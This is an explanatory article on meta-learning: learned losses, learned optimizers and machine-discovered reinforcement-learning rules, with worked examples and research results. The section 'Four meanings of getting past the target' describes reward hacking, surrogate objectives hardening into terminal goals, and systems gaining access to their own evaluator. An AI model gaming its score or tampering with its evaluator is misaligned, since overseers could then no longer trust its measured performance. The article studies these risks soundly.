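# Meta-learned objectives and machine-discovered learning rules

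## Two training loops and where the target is set

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, uses a computer search to improve the training procedure itself. In ordinary training, people choose the quantity a model should minimize and the rule that adjusts the model, and both stay fixed while the model learns. In meta-learning, a second, slower process changes one or both after measuring how well the trained models perform. Researchers have used it to find optimizers, loss functions and whole reinforcement-learning algorithms, and more recently they have had language models write the candidates as code.

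A system of this kind can train on an objective that no person wrote, but it still needs a way to judge which learned objectives are good, usually a score that people chose. It is therefore an open question whether learning the objective frees the system from its designers' target or only moves that target up a level, from the loss to the score that ranks the losses.

### Ordinary training

A model such as a neural network contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, usually written $\theta$. A loss function takes the parameters and some data and returns one number, which is lower when the model does better. For a model that predicts house prices it could be the average squared difference between predicted and actual price. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small move in the opposite direction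 lowers the loss. One gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

The optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, and the formula above is the simplest one. Many optimizers add momentum: they keep a running velocity $v$, replace it at each step by $\mu v - \alpha \nabla L$, and add the result to $\theta$, so that past gradients keep some influence. Someone has to choose $\alpha$ and $\mu$. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) points out that too small a learning rate makes progress slow and too large a one causes fluctuations or divergence. In a run of limited length, where training stops depends on both the loss and the optimizer, although people usually think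 of the loss as fixing where training goes and the optimizer as fixing how it gets there.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning there are no right answers to copy. An agent acts in an environment, for instance a video game, and at each time step $t$ it sees a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a number $r_t$, the reward. Its policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

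$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The agent is trained to achieve a high expected return. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away contributes about 37% of its undiscounted value to that return.

The value function $V(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. A chess position can have high value even if no reward arrives for another thirty moves. *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) notes that the only reason to estimate values is to get more reward. An agent could learn them by playing each game to the end and comparing its estimates with the actual return. Temporal-difference learning is quicker. After every step, it moves $V(s_t)$ a little towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This is called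 bootstrapping because the target includes one of the learner's own later predictions. It lets the agent learn from incomplete sequences of experience, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

The agent generally has no derivative of the game's workings, so it cannot treat the return as a loss and minimize it by gradient steps. Designers therefore write an update rule, a procedure that turns experience into a change in the agent's parameters, and hope that repeating it raises the return. These rules are usually built from policies, values and bootstrapping. Researchers have worked on them for decades, but the rules are only a means to raise the return, so a search may be able to find better ones.

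### The two-loop problem

Call the adjustable part of the training procedure $\eta$. These are the meta-parameters, and they may be a few constants in a loss, the weights of a neural network that outputs parameter changes, or lines of program code. The inner loop is an ordinary training run under $\eta$: it starts from parameters $\theta_0$ and after $N$ updates arrives at $\theta_N$, which depends on $\eta$. The outer loop looks for the $\eta$ that gives the best result:

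$$\eta^* = \arg\max_{\eta}\; F(\eta), \qquad F(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,J(\theta_N(\eta))\,\big].$$

$J$ is the meta-objective, the score of the finished model. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula of this form in which $J$ is the agent's expected return at the end of training. For an image classifier, $J$ could be accuracy on pictures held back from training. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the meta-training tasks and the random starting points. Researchers then judge the discovered rule on unseen meta-test tasks.

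The survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes contemporary neural-network meta-learning by its explicitly defined meta-level objective and its end-to-end optimization of the inner algorithm against that objective. Under a looser definition, almost any tuning of settings by trial and error would count as meta-learning. In the formula, the objective is $J$, and $\eta$ does not affect which function $J$ is. The designers choose $J$ before the search begins, along with the tasks, the number of inner updates and the form that $\eta$ may take.

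*Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (2019) first defines the problem with an idealized inner loop that reaches the exact minimum of the training loss, then approximates that loop with repeated updates. The two versions can have very different solutions.

### A one-step example

Take a model with one parameter $w$, which starts at 0. The inner loss is $(w-p)^2$, where $p$ is the meta-parameter. The designer wants $w$ to be 1, so the meta-objective is $-(w-1)^2$, which has its maximum of zero at $w=1$. The inner loop is one gradient step with learning rate 0.1.

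The gradient of the loss at $w=0$ is $-2p$, so the step takes $w$ to $0.2p$, which equals 1 when $p=5$. The outer loop therefore solves its problem exactly with the loss $(w-5)^2$. The minimum of this loss is at 5, far past the designer's target of 1, because the inner loop can take only one short step.

If someone now takes the learned loss and trains for longer, $w$ after $n$ steps is $5(1-0.8^n)$:

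| Inner steps | $w$ under the learned loss ($p=5$) | $p$ that would have brought $w$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 1.01 |
| to convergence | 5.00 | 1.00 |

At convergence, the meta-objective is $-16$, compared with $-1$ for the untrained model ($w=0$). Long training under the learned loss is therefore much worse than no training.

Suppose the search could also change the learning rate. Then $p=1$ with a learning rate of 0.5 also reaches 1 in one step, and it stays there however long training continues. Both solutions get the top score after one step, so the meta-objective does not favour the one that lasts. A learned objective may therefore differ from the designer's and still give exactly the right result at the training length used in the search, and a perfect score at that length is no evidence of how it will perform at any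 other.

The same kind of failure occurs in real training, where researchers keep the inner runs short because longer ones take too much compute. Wu and colleagues searched for learning rates with runs of around 100 steps and got values too small by several orders of magnitude. Small learning rates damp gradient noise immediately, so they look good after 100 steps, but the slow progress they cause shows up only later.

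### Three ways to search

One can find the $p$ in the example by algebra. For real systems there are three main methods, which differ in what information they require about the inner loop.

A meta-gradient is the derivative of the meta-objective with respect to the meta-parameters, taken through the inner updates. In the example, the chain rule gives $-2(w-1)\times 0.2$. At $p=1$, where $w=0.2$, this is 0.32, which is positive, so the outer loop raises $p$. With many inner steps, the calculation has to run back through all of them, so the updates must be differentiable and the intermediate results must fit in memory. Because whole training lifetimes did not fit, Oh and colleagues used a sliding window of updates. Truncation also helps because derivatives through long chains of updates tend to explode or vanish, but it biases the result, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should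 We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* The advantage of a meta-gradient is that it gives a direction of improvement for every meta-parameter at once.

Evolution strategies do without derivatives. The outer loop makes $m$ copies of the meta-parameters, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ of scale $\sigma$ to each, runs inner training with every copy, and estimates the direction of improvement from the scores:

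$$\nabla_\eta F \approx \frac{1}{m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \epsilon_i\, F(\eta + \sigma\epsilon_i).$$

In the example, trying $p=0$ and $p=2$ gives scores of $-1$ and $-0.36$. Dividing the difference in scores by the distance between the two values of $p$ gives 0.32, the same answer as before. The method uses only the final score, so the inner run can be long and can contain steps that have no derivative. It requires many inner runs, but graphics processors can do many of them in parallel because every copy does the same computation. Goldie and colleagues report that meta-learning experiments can take thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is a Google chip for machine learning).

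The third method has a language model write the candidates. The model receives the code of earlier candidates with their scores and writes a new loss or update rule. An automatic procedure, called the evaluator, then runs inner training with the new candidate and adds its score to the next prompt. Each candidate draws on some knowledge of the field, so these searches typically evaluate only tens of algorithms. The search that produced the optimizer Lion randomly mutated and recombined programs, and it evaluated 30,000 in a single run. The language model's output is also readable code, whereas a learned rule in the form of a neural network is close to opaque.

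Goldie and colleagues compared these approaches on several components of reinforcement learning, and none was best on all of them. When the task was to replace part of a standard loss, the language model's candidates did worse than evolved networks on the meta-training environments but did best on unseen ones, probably because they stayed close to the hand-designed algorithm that the search started from, which already worked in a wide range of environments. The method needs such a starting point, and the learned rules depended on settings that the researchers had tuned separately for each environment. On an optimizer with a dozen inputs, the language model failed badly, and many of its proposals did not even run. The model was OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, so this failure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Each search also ran only once, because of the cost.

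### Origins

Two of the three methods are more than thirty years old, and the ambition behind them is a little older. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, to itself, with a meta-level that evolved better breeding methods, a meta-meta-level above that, and so on. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, counts the thesis as his first publication on meta-learning. The practical results were limited, and he acknowledged in the thesis that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the day were far too slow. He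 also held that such a system needs some outside evolutionary pressure to organize itself sensibly.

Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier began more modestly in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, from the early 1990s. They treated the rule that changes the strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, as a function with adjustable parameters. The function used only information available at the synapse, and the same function applied to many neurons. They proposed fitting the parameters by gradient descent or genetic algorithms, forerunners of the first two methods above.

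In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers used 35 bits to encode each rule for changing a network's connection weights. Each weight change was a weighted sum of ten terms: the input, the output, the correct answer, the current weight, and their pairwise products. Starting from 40 random rules, he ran an evolutionary search for 1,000 generations. To score a rule, he trained small networks with it for ten passes through the data on each of 20 tasks and measured their accuracy, with 50% as chance. The best rules from ten runs averaged 92%. In about a fifth of all runs, the search rediscovered the delta rule, a standard method from around 1960 that changes each weight in proportion to the input times the error. Chalmers conceded that his choice of terms had made this possible.

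He then tested the evolved rules on ten new tasks, where they scored 91.9%, about as well as before. But when he repeated the search with a single task, the winning rules averaged 89.7% on that task and 53% on new ones, so they were hardly learning rules at all. The gap closed only when the search used about ten tasks.

### Four meanings of getting past the target

In these cases, saying that a system got past its designers' target could mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

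The least dramatic is beating the designers' algorithm. The rule that Oh and colleagues discovered achieved higher returns than A2C, a standard hand-designed method, on most of its training environments. It also outperformed the kind of algorithm used as its outer loop, so a search can produce an algorithm better than the one that ran it. On Atari games, which were not used in meta-training, it still trailed A2C overall. Such results show that hand-designed methods can be improved, but they don't change the target, because higher return is what the designers asked for.

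A system can also form new intermediate objectives. In work by Oh and colleagues, each agent output a vector of 30 numbers, and the learned rule determined what the numbers should predict. The outer loop rewarded only return, apart from some terms that kept training stable, yet the vectors came to carry nearly all the information in a value function, and the learned rule used them for bootstrapping. This objective, which nobody had specified, is a surrogate objective, meaning that a system pursues it because optimizing it tends to raise another score. The 5 in the one-step example is also a surrogate objective. Such an objective would become a terminal goal if a trained system pursued it for its own sake, even where doing so no longer raised the original score.

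Reward hacking is the term researchers use when a system exploits its designers' score by getting a high number in a way that defeats the score's purpose. Chalmers's single-task rules are a mild, early example. The score was supposed to measure the ability to learn, but the search found rules that earned almost 90% without it. A system can do this without any intention to cheat, by optimizing the score as written rather than as the designers meant it. A stronger search makes this more likely if the score stays equally crude.

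In the remaining case, the system replaces the standard of success by changing $J$, or whatever applies $J$, so that different outcomes count as good. A two-loop search cannot do this by solving its problem well, because it can only vary $\eta$. If the outer loop could also edit $J$, some further criterion would still have to decide which edits to keep, and the top level of Schmidhuber's stack of meta-levels has the same problem. The possible exceptions are systems whose learning procedure can modify itself with no separate procedure above it, systems that gain access to their own evaluator, and trained models that keep a surrogate as a terminal goal after the outer loop has stopped.

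## Loss functions learned from data

The most direct way to learn an objective is to replace the hand-written loss with a small neural network and let the outer loop adjust its weights. In supervised learning, this loss network takes the model's prediction $\hat y$ and the correct answer $y$ and returns one number, $\ell_\eta(\hat y, y)$, where $\eta$ now stands for the network's weights. In reinforcement learning it takes a stretch of the agent's experience and the output of the current policy. The model then follows this number downhill, as it would a squared error. By the chain rule, the gradient has two factors:

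$$\nabla_\theta \ell_\eta = \frac{\partial \ell_\eta}{\partial \hat y}\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \theta}.$$

The gradient used in training is the product of two factors. The loss network supplies the first, which sets the direction and strength with which each output should move, and the model supplies the second, which describes how its outputs depend on its parameters. The value of the loss doesn't matter, since adding a constant to it would leave training unchanged. A falling learned loss is therefore no evidence that the model is improving. According to *Subjective functions* (2025), a loss with no outside score to check it could become vacuous, for instance by giving every output the maximal reward. Researchers usually prevent this by tying the loss to an objective measure of performance, so on this account they have not yet produced truly subjective objectives.

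### Evolved Policy Gradients

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) learned losses for simulated robots that had to walk, hop or reach for a target. Gravity, limb lengths or the goal varied slightly between training runs. The loss network took as input the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps and the current policy's output. It condensed this history with filters that slide along the time axis, so the loss could change with how learning had gone so far.

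The outer loop used evolution strategies, with 64 noisy copies of the loss network and four workers per copy. Each worker drew a random task, trained a new policy from scratch for between about 8,000 and 65,000 time steps, and returned the finished policy's average return, the score the designers supplied. The outer loop used these returns to update the loss network 5,000 times. Because an agent cannot learn from a random loss network, the researchers mixed in a hand-designed loss and gradually faded it out over the first 500 updates. In one reaching task, each worker ran about 196 million time steps in sequence.

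The main baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard hand-designed method. Agents trained with the learned loss improved faster than PPO agents and reached higher returns in all the comparisons. The set-up somewhat favoured the learned loss because agents updated their policies after every 32 to 128 steps, and Houthooft and colleagues acknowledge that methods like PPO have trouble with so little data per update.

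In four of the seven task families, the loss network had no access to reward, while the PPO agents did. The outer loop had used the reward to shape the loss, so the loss network's weights encoded the goal. This is useful when reward is easy to measure in a simulator but hard to measure in the real world. It also means that if the designers changed the goal, a new training run would not correct the loss. When the target hopping direction varied between runs, the researchers had to give the loss network the reward as an input. Agents trained with this loss tried one direction, then the other, and usually settled on the right one, whereas PPO agents often got stuck.

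To test transfer, the researchers evolved a loss for a four-legged robot whose goals always lay to its right, then put the goals on its left. They compared the loss with two methods that learn the policy along with the way it adapts. RL², a recurrent network that adapts through its internal memory, kept walking right. MAML, which learns a good starting point for the policy, also walked right until it had taken several gradient steps. New agents trained on the evolved loss learned to go left.

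A loss evolved for runs of 128 policy updates made the hopper's return decline and then collapse when training continued to 1,536 updates. This is the same failure as in the one-step example, but in a real system. The researchers fixed it by starting each inner run from a randomly chosen policy that earlier runs had trained, so that the outer loop also scored the later stages of learning.

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft and colleagues (2018) did not expect a loss evolved for one family of tasks to work on a very different one, such as the video game Space Invaders, whereas the same standard loss works on both robots and games. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) also objected that the left-right test, which evolved a loss on goals to the agent's right and tested it on goals to the left, changed only the goal and not the environment.

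### ML³ and information the model never gets

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, used meta-gradients instead, in a method called ML³. The model takes one step on the learned loss, from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \ell_\eta$. A conventional task loss, such as squared error, then scores the updated model, and the outer loop differentiates that score with respect to the loss network's weights:

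$$\nabla_\eta L_{\text{task}}(\theta') = -\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell_\eta}{\partial \theta\,\partial \eta}.$$

The last factor is how much the learned loss's slope changes when a weight of the loss network changes. If a steeper slope on some parameter would have led to a lower task loss, the outer loop makes it steeper. The calculation can run back through several inner steps, but updating the loss network after every inner step worked better.

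The researchers trained loss networks with two layers of 40 neurons on one task, either fitting a sine curve or telling two digits apart, then tested them on new tasks of the same kind. Models trained on the learned loss improved faster than models trained on the task loss. Part of this gain may be trivial, because both used the same fixed learning rate of 0.001, and a steeper loss produces larger steps at the same learning rate. On two simulated control tasks, where the task loss came from the designers' reward, ML³ needed on average a fifth as many samples as PPO to reach 80% of task performance.

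Bechtle and colleagues' more original idea was to use information during meta-training that would not be available later. Suppose we fit a model $\sin(\omega x)$ to data generated by a sine wave of unknown frequency $\nu$. As a function of $\omega$, the squared error has many local minima, and gradient descent gets stuck in them. During meta-training, Bechtle and colleagues knew the true frequency and used $(\omega-\nu)^2$ as the task loss. The loss network still took only predictions and targets as inputs, but the loss it learned had a single valley leading to the right frequency. They also learned a loss for modelling a robot arm's movements, using a simulator's exact values for how the arm's mass is distributed. The loss learned with these values beat squared error on both arms tested, while the loss learned without them did worse than squared error on one of the arms.

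In another task, an underpowered car has to back away from its goal to gain enough speed to climb a hill, so minimizing the distance to the goal fails. When the designers' score during meta-training included intermediate goal positions, new policies trained on the resulting loss reached the top within a few updates. Without those positions, they did not. In these experiments, the designers could give the inner loop less information because they gave the outer loop more, including the car's detour up the opposite slope.

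### MetaGenRL and transfer between robots

*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) introduces MetaGenRL, which aims to learn a loss that works on an entirely different robot body. It uses a recurrent network that processes an episode backwards, so that what happened after an action can affect how the loss treats it. At each step, the network receives the reward, the action taken, the action the current policy would take, the time and two value estimates. It does not receive the robot's observations, and it averages over the components of an action, so the same 15,000 weights work for robots with different numbers of joints.

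A second network, the critic, estimates the return that will follow an action. After the policy is updated on the learned loss, the critic evaluates the new policy's actions, and the meta-gradient flows back through the critic, the policy and the update to the loss network. The outer loop therefore gets a signal after every update, before the agent has finished training. Twenty agents shared one loss network, and meta-training took 12 million environment steps in total. In Kirsch and colleagues' comparison, Evolved Policy Gradients failed to find a good loss even with a billion steps.

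The average returns on robots left out of meta-training were as follows. DDPG is a hand-designed method that trains the policy directly to maximize the critic's value estimate. The version used here includes later refinements known as TD3.

| Test task | Meta-trained on | MetaGenRL | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | Cheetah, lunar lander | 2,363 | 1,894 | 2,718 |
| Two-legged cheetah | Hopper, lunar lander | 4,160 | 1,455 | 8,315 |
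| Lunar lander | Cheetah, hopper | 18 | 187 | 288 |

On the unseen hopper, the earlier methods Evolved Policy Gradients and RL² scored 8 and 5, so MetaGenRL was an advance in transfer. It beat PPO on two of the three tasks, but DDPG beat it on all three, even though MetaGenRL is built on the same critic. Transfer to the lunar lander was poor, and meta-training on four environments instead of two did not reliably help. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that the loss network may be unable to distinguish the environments because it has no access to observations. Some agents also got stuck early in training, perhaps because the loss network gets feedback only from competent agents late in meta-training and becomes less suited to training beginners.

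This method also optimizes the designers' reward less directly. The designers supplied the reward and the hand-written rule that trains the critic, but the outer loop maximizes the critic's estimate of the return, which can be wrong. Lan, Yan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* that a lower outer loss does not necessarily mean a higher return, because the targets are biased and keep changing as the agent learns.

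### Searching only among sound algorithms

The learned losses so far came with no guarantee that following them would improve the agent at all. Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, described a large family of algorithms that do have one. The family uses the advantage $A(s,a)$, the amount by which taking action $a$ in state $s$ beats the policy's average there. Each update solves

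$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\pi_k}(\pi|s)\big],$$

where $D$, the drift, is a penalty for moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$. It can be almost any function that meets two conditions: it is never negative and equals zero when the policy does not change, and its gradient is also zero at that point.

The first condition prevents the policy from getting worse. Keeping the current policy scores zero, because its average advantage over itself and its drift are both zero. The best update must therefore score at least zero, so its expected advantage is at least as large as its drift, and the return cannot fall. The second condition prevents the process from stalling at a suboptimal policy. If a better policy exists, a small move towards it raises the expected advantage in proportion to the size of the move, while the drift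 near the current policy grows more slowly. A small enough move therefore scores above zero, so the process can stop only at an optimal policy.

PPO fits this template. It stops rewarding the agent for raising the probability of a good action once $r$, the action's new probability divided by its old one, passes a threshold such as 1.2. This amounts to a drift that is zero up to the threshold and then cancels any further gain. Kuba and colleagues also show that one early variant of PPO falls outside the family. That variant adjusted the strength of its penalty in sudden jumps and had performed poorly in practice.

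The constraint does not guarantee fast learning. A drift multiplied by a thousand still satisfies both conditions, but agents would hardly learn under it. The proof also assumes exact advantages and an exact solution to each update, whereas real agents estimate the advantages and approximate the solution with a few gradient steps. As stated in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024), the result guarantees an optimal return only in the limit.

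The constraint rules out terms that would change the target an agent is trained towards. It excludes a penalty for straying from a fixed reference policy, because that penalty is not zero at the current policy. It also excludes a permanent bonus for random behaviour, which would keep pushing an agent away from the best policy even after the agent had found it. In theory, every algorithm in the family ends at the policies that are optimal for the designers' reward, so a search within the family can change how an agent reaches those policies but not which policies are optimal.

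### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched this family by making the drift a neural network. They gave it eight inputs computed from $r$ and $A$, such as $(1-r)$, $(1-r)^2A$ and $\log(r)A$, all of which are zero at $r=1$. The network has no bias terms, so zero inputs give a zero output. A final step subtracts one millionth and replaces negative values with zero, which makes the drift non-negative everywhere and flat around $r=1$. The drift therefore meets the conditions whatever weights the search tries.

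The meta-objective was the finished agent's return, which the researchers maximized with evolution strategies. They added PPO's drift to the network's output, so the search began near PPO and could have stayed there if PPO were optimal. They meta-trained on a single task, Ant, a four-legged robot in the Brax physics simulator, with 30 million time steps per inner run. The search took two days on four GPUs. They also ran a search from scratch for two days on 350 TPUs. It rediscovered some of PPO's clipping, but the result performed much worse.

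A plot of how strongly the learned algorithm, Learnt Policy Optimisation, pushes each action's probability up or down showed two main differences from PPO. When an action looks good, the upward push weakens gradually as that probability rises, whereas PPO's stops abruptly. When an action looks bad, the algorithm lowers its probability only to a certain point, and beyond that pushes it back up. This second feature keeps the agent trying actions that have done badly so far but may turn out better later. Policies stayed more random than under PPO, even though the designers had not added a bonus for exploration.

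The researchers then wrote a formula with just these two features. This is Discovered Policy Optimisation, and its drift is

$$f(r,A)=\begin{cases}\max\big(0,\;(r-1)A-2\tanh\frac{(r-1)A}{2}\big) & A\ge 0,\\[4pt] \max\big(0,\;A\log r-0.6\tanh\frac{A\log r}{0.6}\big) & A<0.\end{cases}$$

For an action with advantage 1, the update still pushes the probability up at 94% of full strength when the probability has risen by half, and at 42% when it has tripled. For an action with advantage $-1$, the update starts pushing the probability back up once it falls to about 56% of its old value.

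The formula performed as well as the network it imitates. Both beat PPO in most of the Brax environments, over ten runs each, although Lu and colleagues had meta-trained only on Ant and kept the settings that others had tuned for PPO. They also report transfer to MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games that differ greatly from the robot tasks, again with settings tuned for PPO. Two lines of algebra can replace the network, which is good evidence that those two features account for most of the gain. The researchers worry that the search may have adapted to quirks of Brax's PPO code, which favours short running time over efficient use of data.

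### Evolved losses for classification

In image classification, the standard loss is cross-entropy, $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\log y_i$, where $x_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $y_i$ is the network's output for class $i$. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, evolved alternatives as formulas. Their genetic algorithm combined $x$, $y$, $1$ and $-1$ using arithmetic, logarithms, squares and square roots. For each candidate, it trained a network on handwritten digits for 2,000 steps and scored it by accuracy on held-back images. The most notable result, which they named Baikal, was

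$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big(\log y_i-\frac{x_i}{y_i}\Big).$$

After full training, average test accuracy was 98.99% with cross-entropy, 99.33% with Baikal, and 99.47% with a version of Baikal whose coefficients were tuned by a second search. Baikal also beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that the search had not used, especially in short training runs.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the output for the correct class, $y$, approaches 1, but Baikal reaches a minimum and then rises. With two classes, setting its derivative to zero gives $2y^2=1$, so the minimum is at $y\approx 0.71$. For ten digits, it is at about 0.32, with the other nine classes at about 0.08 each. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen concluded that Baikal helps by preventing overconfidence, which makes a network less likely to memorize its training images. In support, they found that Baikal's advantage grew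 as they reduced the number of training images, and that the network's outputs looked almost the same as those under an existing human-designed penalty on confident predictions. A follow-up, *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020), gives the same explanation.

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest output, so an output of 0.32 for the right digit counts as correct if it is the highest. The outputs would be badly wrong if read as probabilities, but the designers' score did not measure calibration, so the search did not select for it.

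Many loss functions evolved as free-form formulas have discontinuities, and a small mutation can change a function completely. *Optimizing Loss Functions Through Multivariate Taylor Polynomial Parameterization* (2020) therefore replaced the formulas with polynomials whose coefficients the search could adjust smoothly.

### Learned losses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly kept a hand-designed method and learned one part of it. *Beyond KL Divergence* (2026) studies GRPO, a relative of PPO for training language models to reason. It uses evolution strategies to learn how GRPO should measure the distance between the old policy and the new one, scoring each candidate measure by final task performance. It also compares the evolved measures with randomly initialized ones, which take much less compute to obtain.

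*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also uses a constraint to protect the designers' target. A language model is trained to maximize a reward fitted to people's judgements, and a learned function adds bonuses along the way. If each bonus is the difference between the values of some function at two successive states, the bonuses cancel over an episode except at its ends, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The method only penalizes departures from this form, so the protection is approximate, although the calculated effect on the ranking was at most 0.001. Any fault in the original reward therefore survives the shaping.

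*Distribution-Free Pretraining of Classification Losses via Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) evolves a reusable classification loss without real datasets by scoring candidate losses directly on predicted probabilities.

In other searches, language models now write losses as code. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), the searches replaced the squared error used to train the critic with a loss that limits the influence of large errors. This change appeared in 16 of 17 winning variants of one standard algorithm, and in 8 of 9 winners for two others. Statisticians have used such losses for decades, so the search found a better choice for this setting but not a new kind of objective. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates tasks for automated algorithm discovery, includes a more unusual loss for language modelling that both encourages and penalizes certainty. This loss did nearly as well as the best candidates on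 the meta-training tasks and on unseen ones. The algorithms with the highest meta-training scores generally did not transfer well.

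## Learned optimizers

The outer loop can also leave the designers' loss as it is and learn only the step that the model takes in response. Ordinary gradient descent takes the step $-\alpha\nabla L$. A learned optimizer replaces this formula with a function $U_\eta$, usually a small neural network:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + U_\eta\big(\nabla L(\theta_t),\, s_t\big),$$

where $s_t$ stores statistics of earlier gradients. The designers' loss now has two jobs: its gradients drive the inner loop, and its value tells the outer loop how well the inner loop went. A falling loss is also evidence of progress again, which it was not when the loss itself was learned. But nothing forces $U_\eta$ to point downhill. The network can output any step at all, and a bad one can ruin a model whose loss is perfectly sensible.

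### Inputs, output and score

The usual point of comparison is Adam, a hand-designed optimizer. For every parameter, it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes a parameter with tiny gradients move about as far as one with huge gradients. AdamW, a common variant, also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step (weight decay).

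*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard learned optimizer, a small network that receives 39 numbers for each parameter of the model it trains. These include the gradient, the parameter's current value, three averages of the gradient with short, medium and long memories, an average of the squared gradient, and averages over the parameter's row and column in the weight matrix. Another 11 numbers encode how many steps have passed. The network outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $q$, and the parameter changes by $-0.001\,d\,e^{0.001q}$. The same network, with about 2,400 weights, is applied to each parameter separately, so it can train a model of any size.

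The outer loop scores an optimizer by the loss of the models that the optimizer trains. Designers either average this loss over the whole training run or measure it only at the end, and the choice affects how the optimizer behaves.

### From 100-step runs to VeLO

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory, as the optimizer and kept a separate copy of the memory for each parameter. They trained the LSTM on runs of 100 steps, calculating meta-gradients through 20 steps at a time. Using only the final loss would have left most of these 20-step segments without a training signal, so they summed the loss over every step.

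On a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the LSTM clearly beat Adam and other standard optimizers, even though the researchers had tuned their learning rates. It still worked when they doubled the width of the digit network, added a layer or ran training for 200 steps. It failed when they replaced the network's sigmoid activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input, with a ReLU. This was a serious limit because ReLU is a standard choice.

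Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made the largest attempt to get past such limits with VeLO, a learned optimizer trained at Google using about 4,000 TPU-months of compute. For each weight matrix, an LSTM takes summary statistics and generates the weights of a tiny network, which then computes the step for each parameter in the matrix. The outer loop used evolution strategies on complete training runs and scored only the final loss. The meta-training tasks covered many kinds of model, with random changes to make them more varied.

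Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 fairly small tasks that resembled the meta-training tasks. It beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them and was more than four times as fast on about half. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of another strong optimizer. VeLO learned its own step-size schedule, with small steps at the start and towards the end. Because it was meta-trained to minimize only the final loss, the loss sometimes levelled off or rose during a run, then dropped sharply just before the end.

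To do this, VeLO needs to know in advance how long the run will last. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four larger tasks in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* They found that the length they gave VeLO needed tuning, although VeLO was promoted as having nothing to tune. VeLO reached the target training loss in time only when they set the length to 75% of the available budget on an advertising dataset, and to 100% on a dataset of molecules. They also found no consistent advantage in speed or final loss over hand-designed optimizers with default settings. The test covered only four tasks, and VeLO got the lowest training loss on one of them, but these tasks are closer to practical use than most of the 83.

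Metz and colleagues, who developed VeLO, reported that it fell behind other optimizers on models above roughly 500 million parameters and on runs approaching 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its meta-training. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard optimizer. It also worked poorly when used to continue a finished run, because every run in meta-training had started from random parameters.

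### Celo2

*Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, February 2026) reported much better transfer from 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. Its optimizer no longer learns the step size. People set the learning rate and its schedule, as they do for AdamW, and the network supplies only the direction and relative sizes of the parameter updates. An earlier version, Celo, also learned the schedule, and the researchers attribute its failure on large tasks to this.

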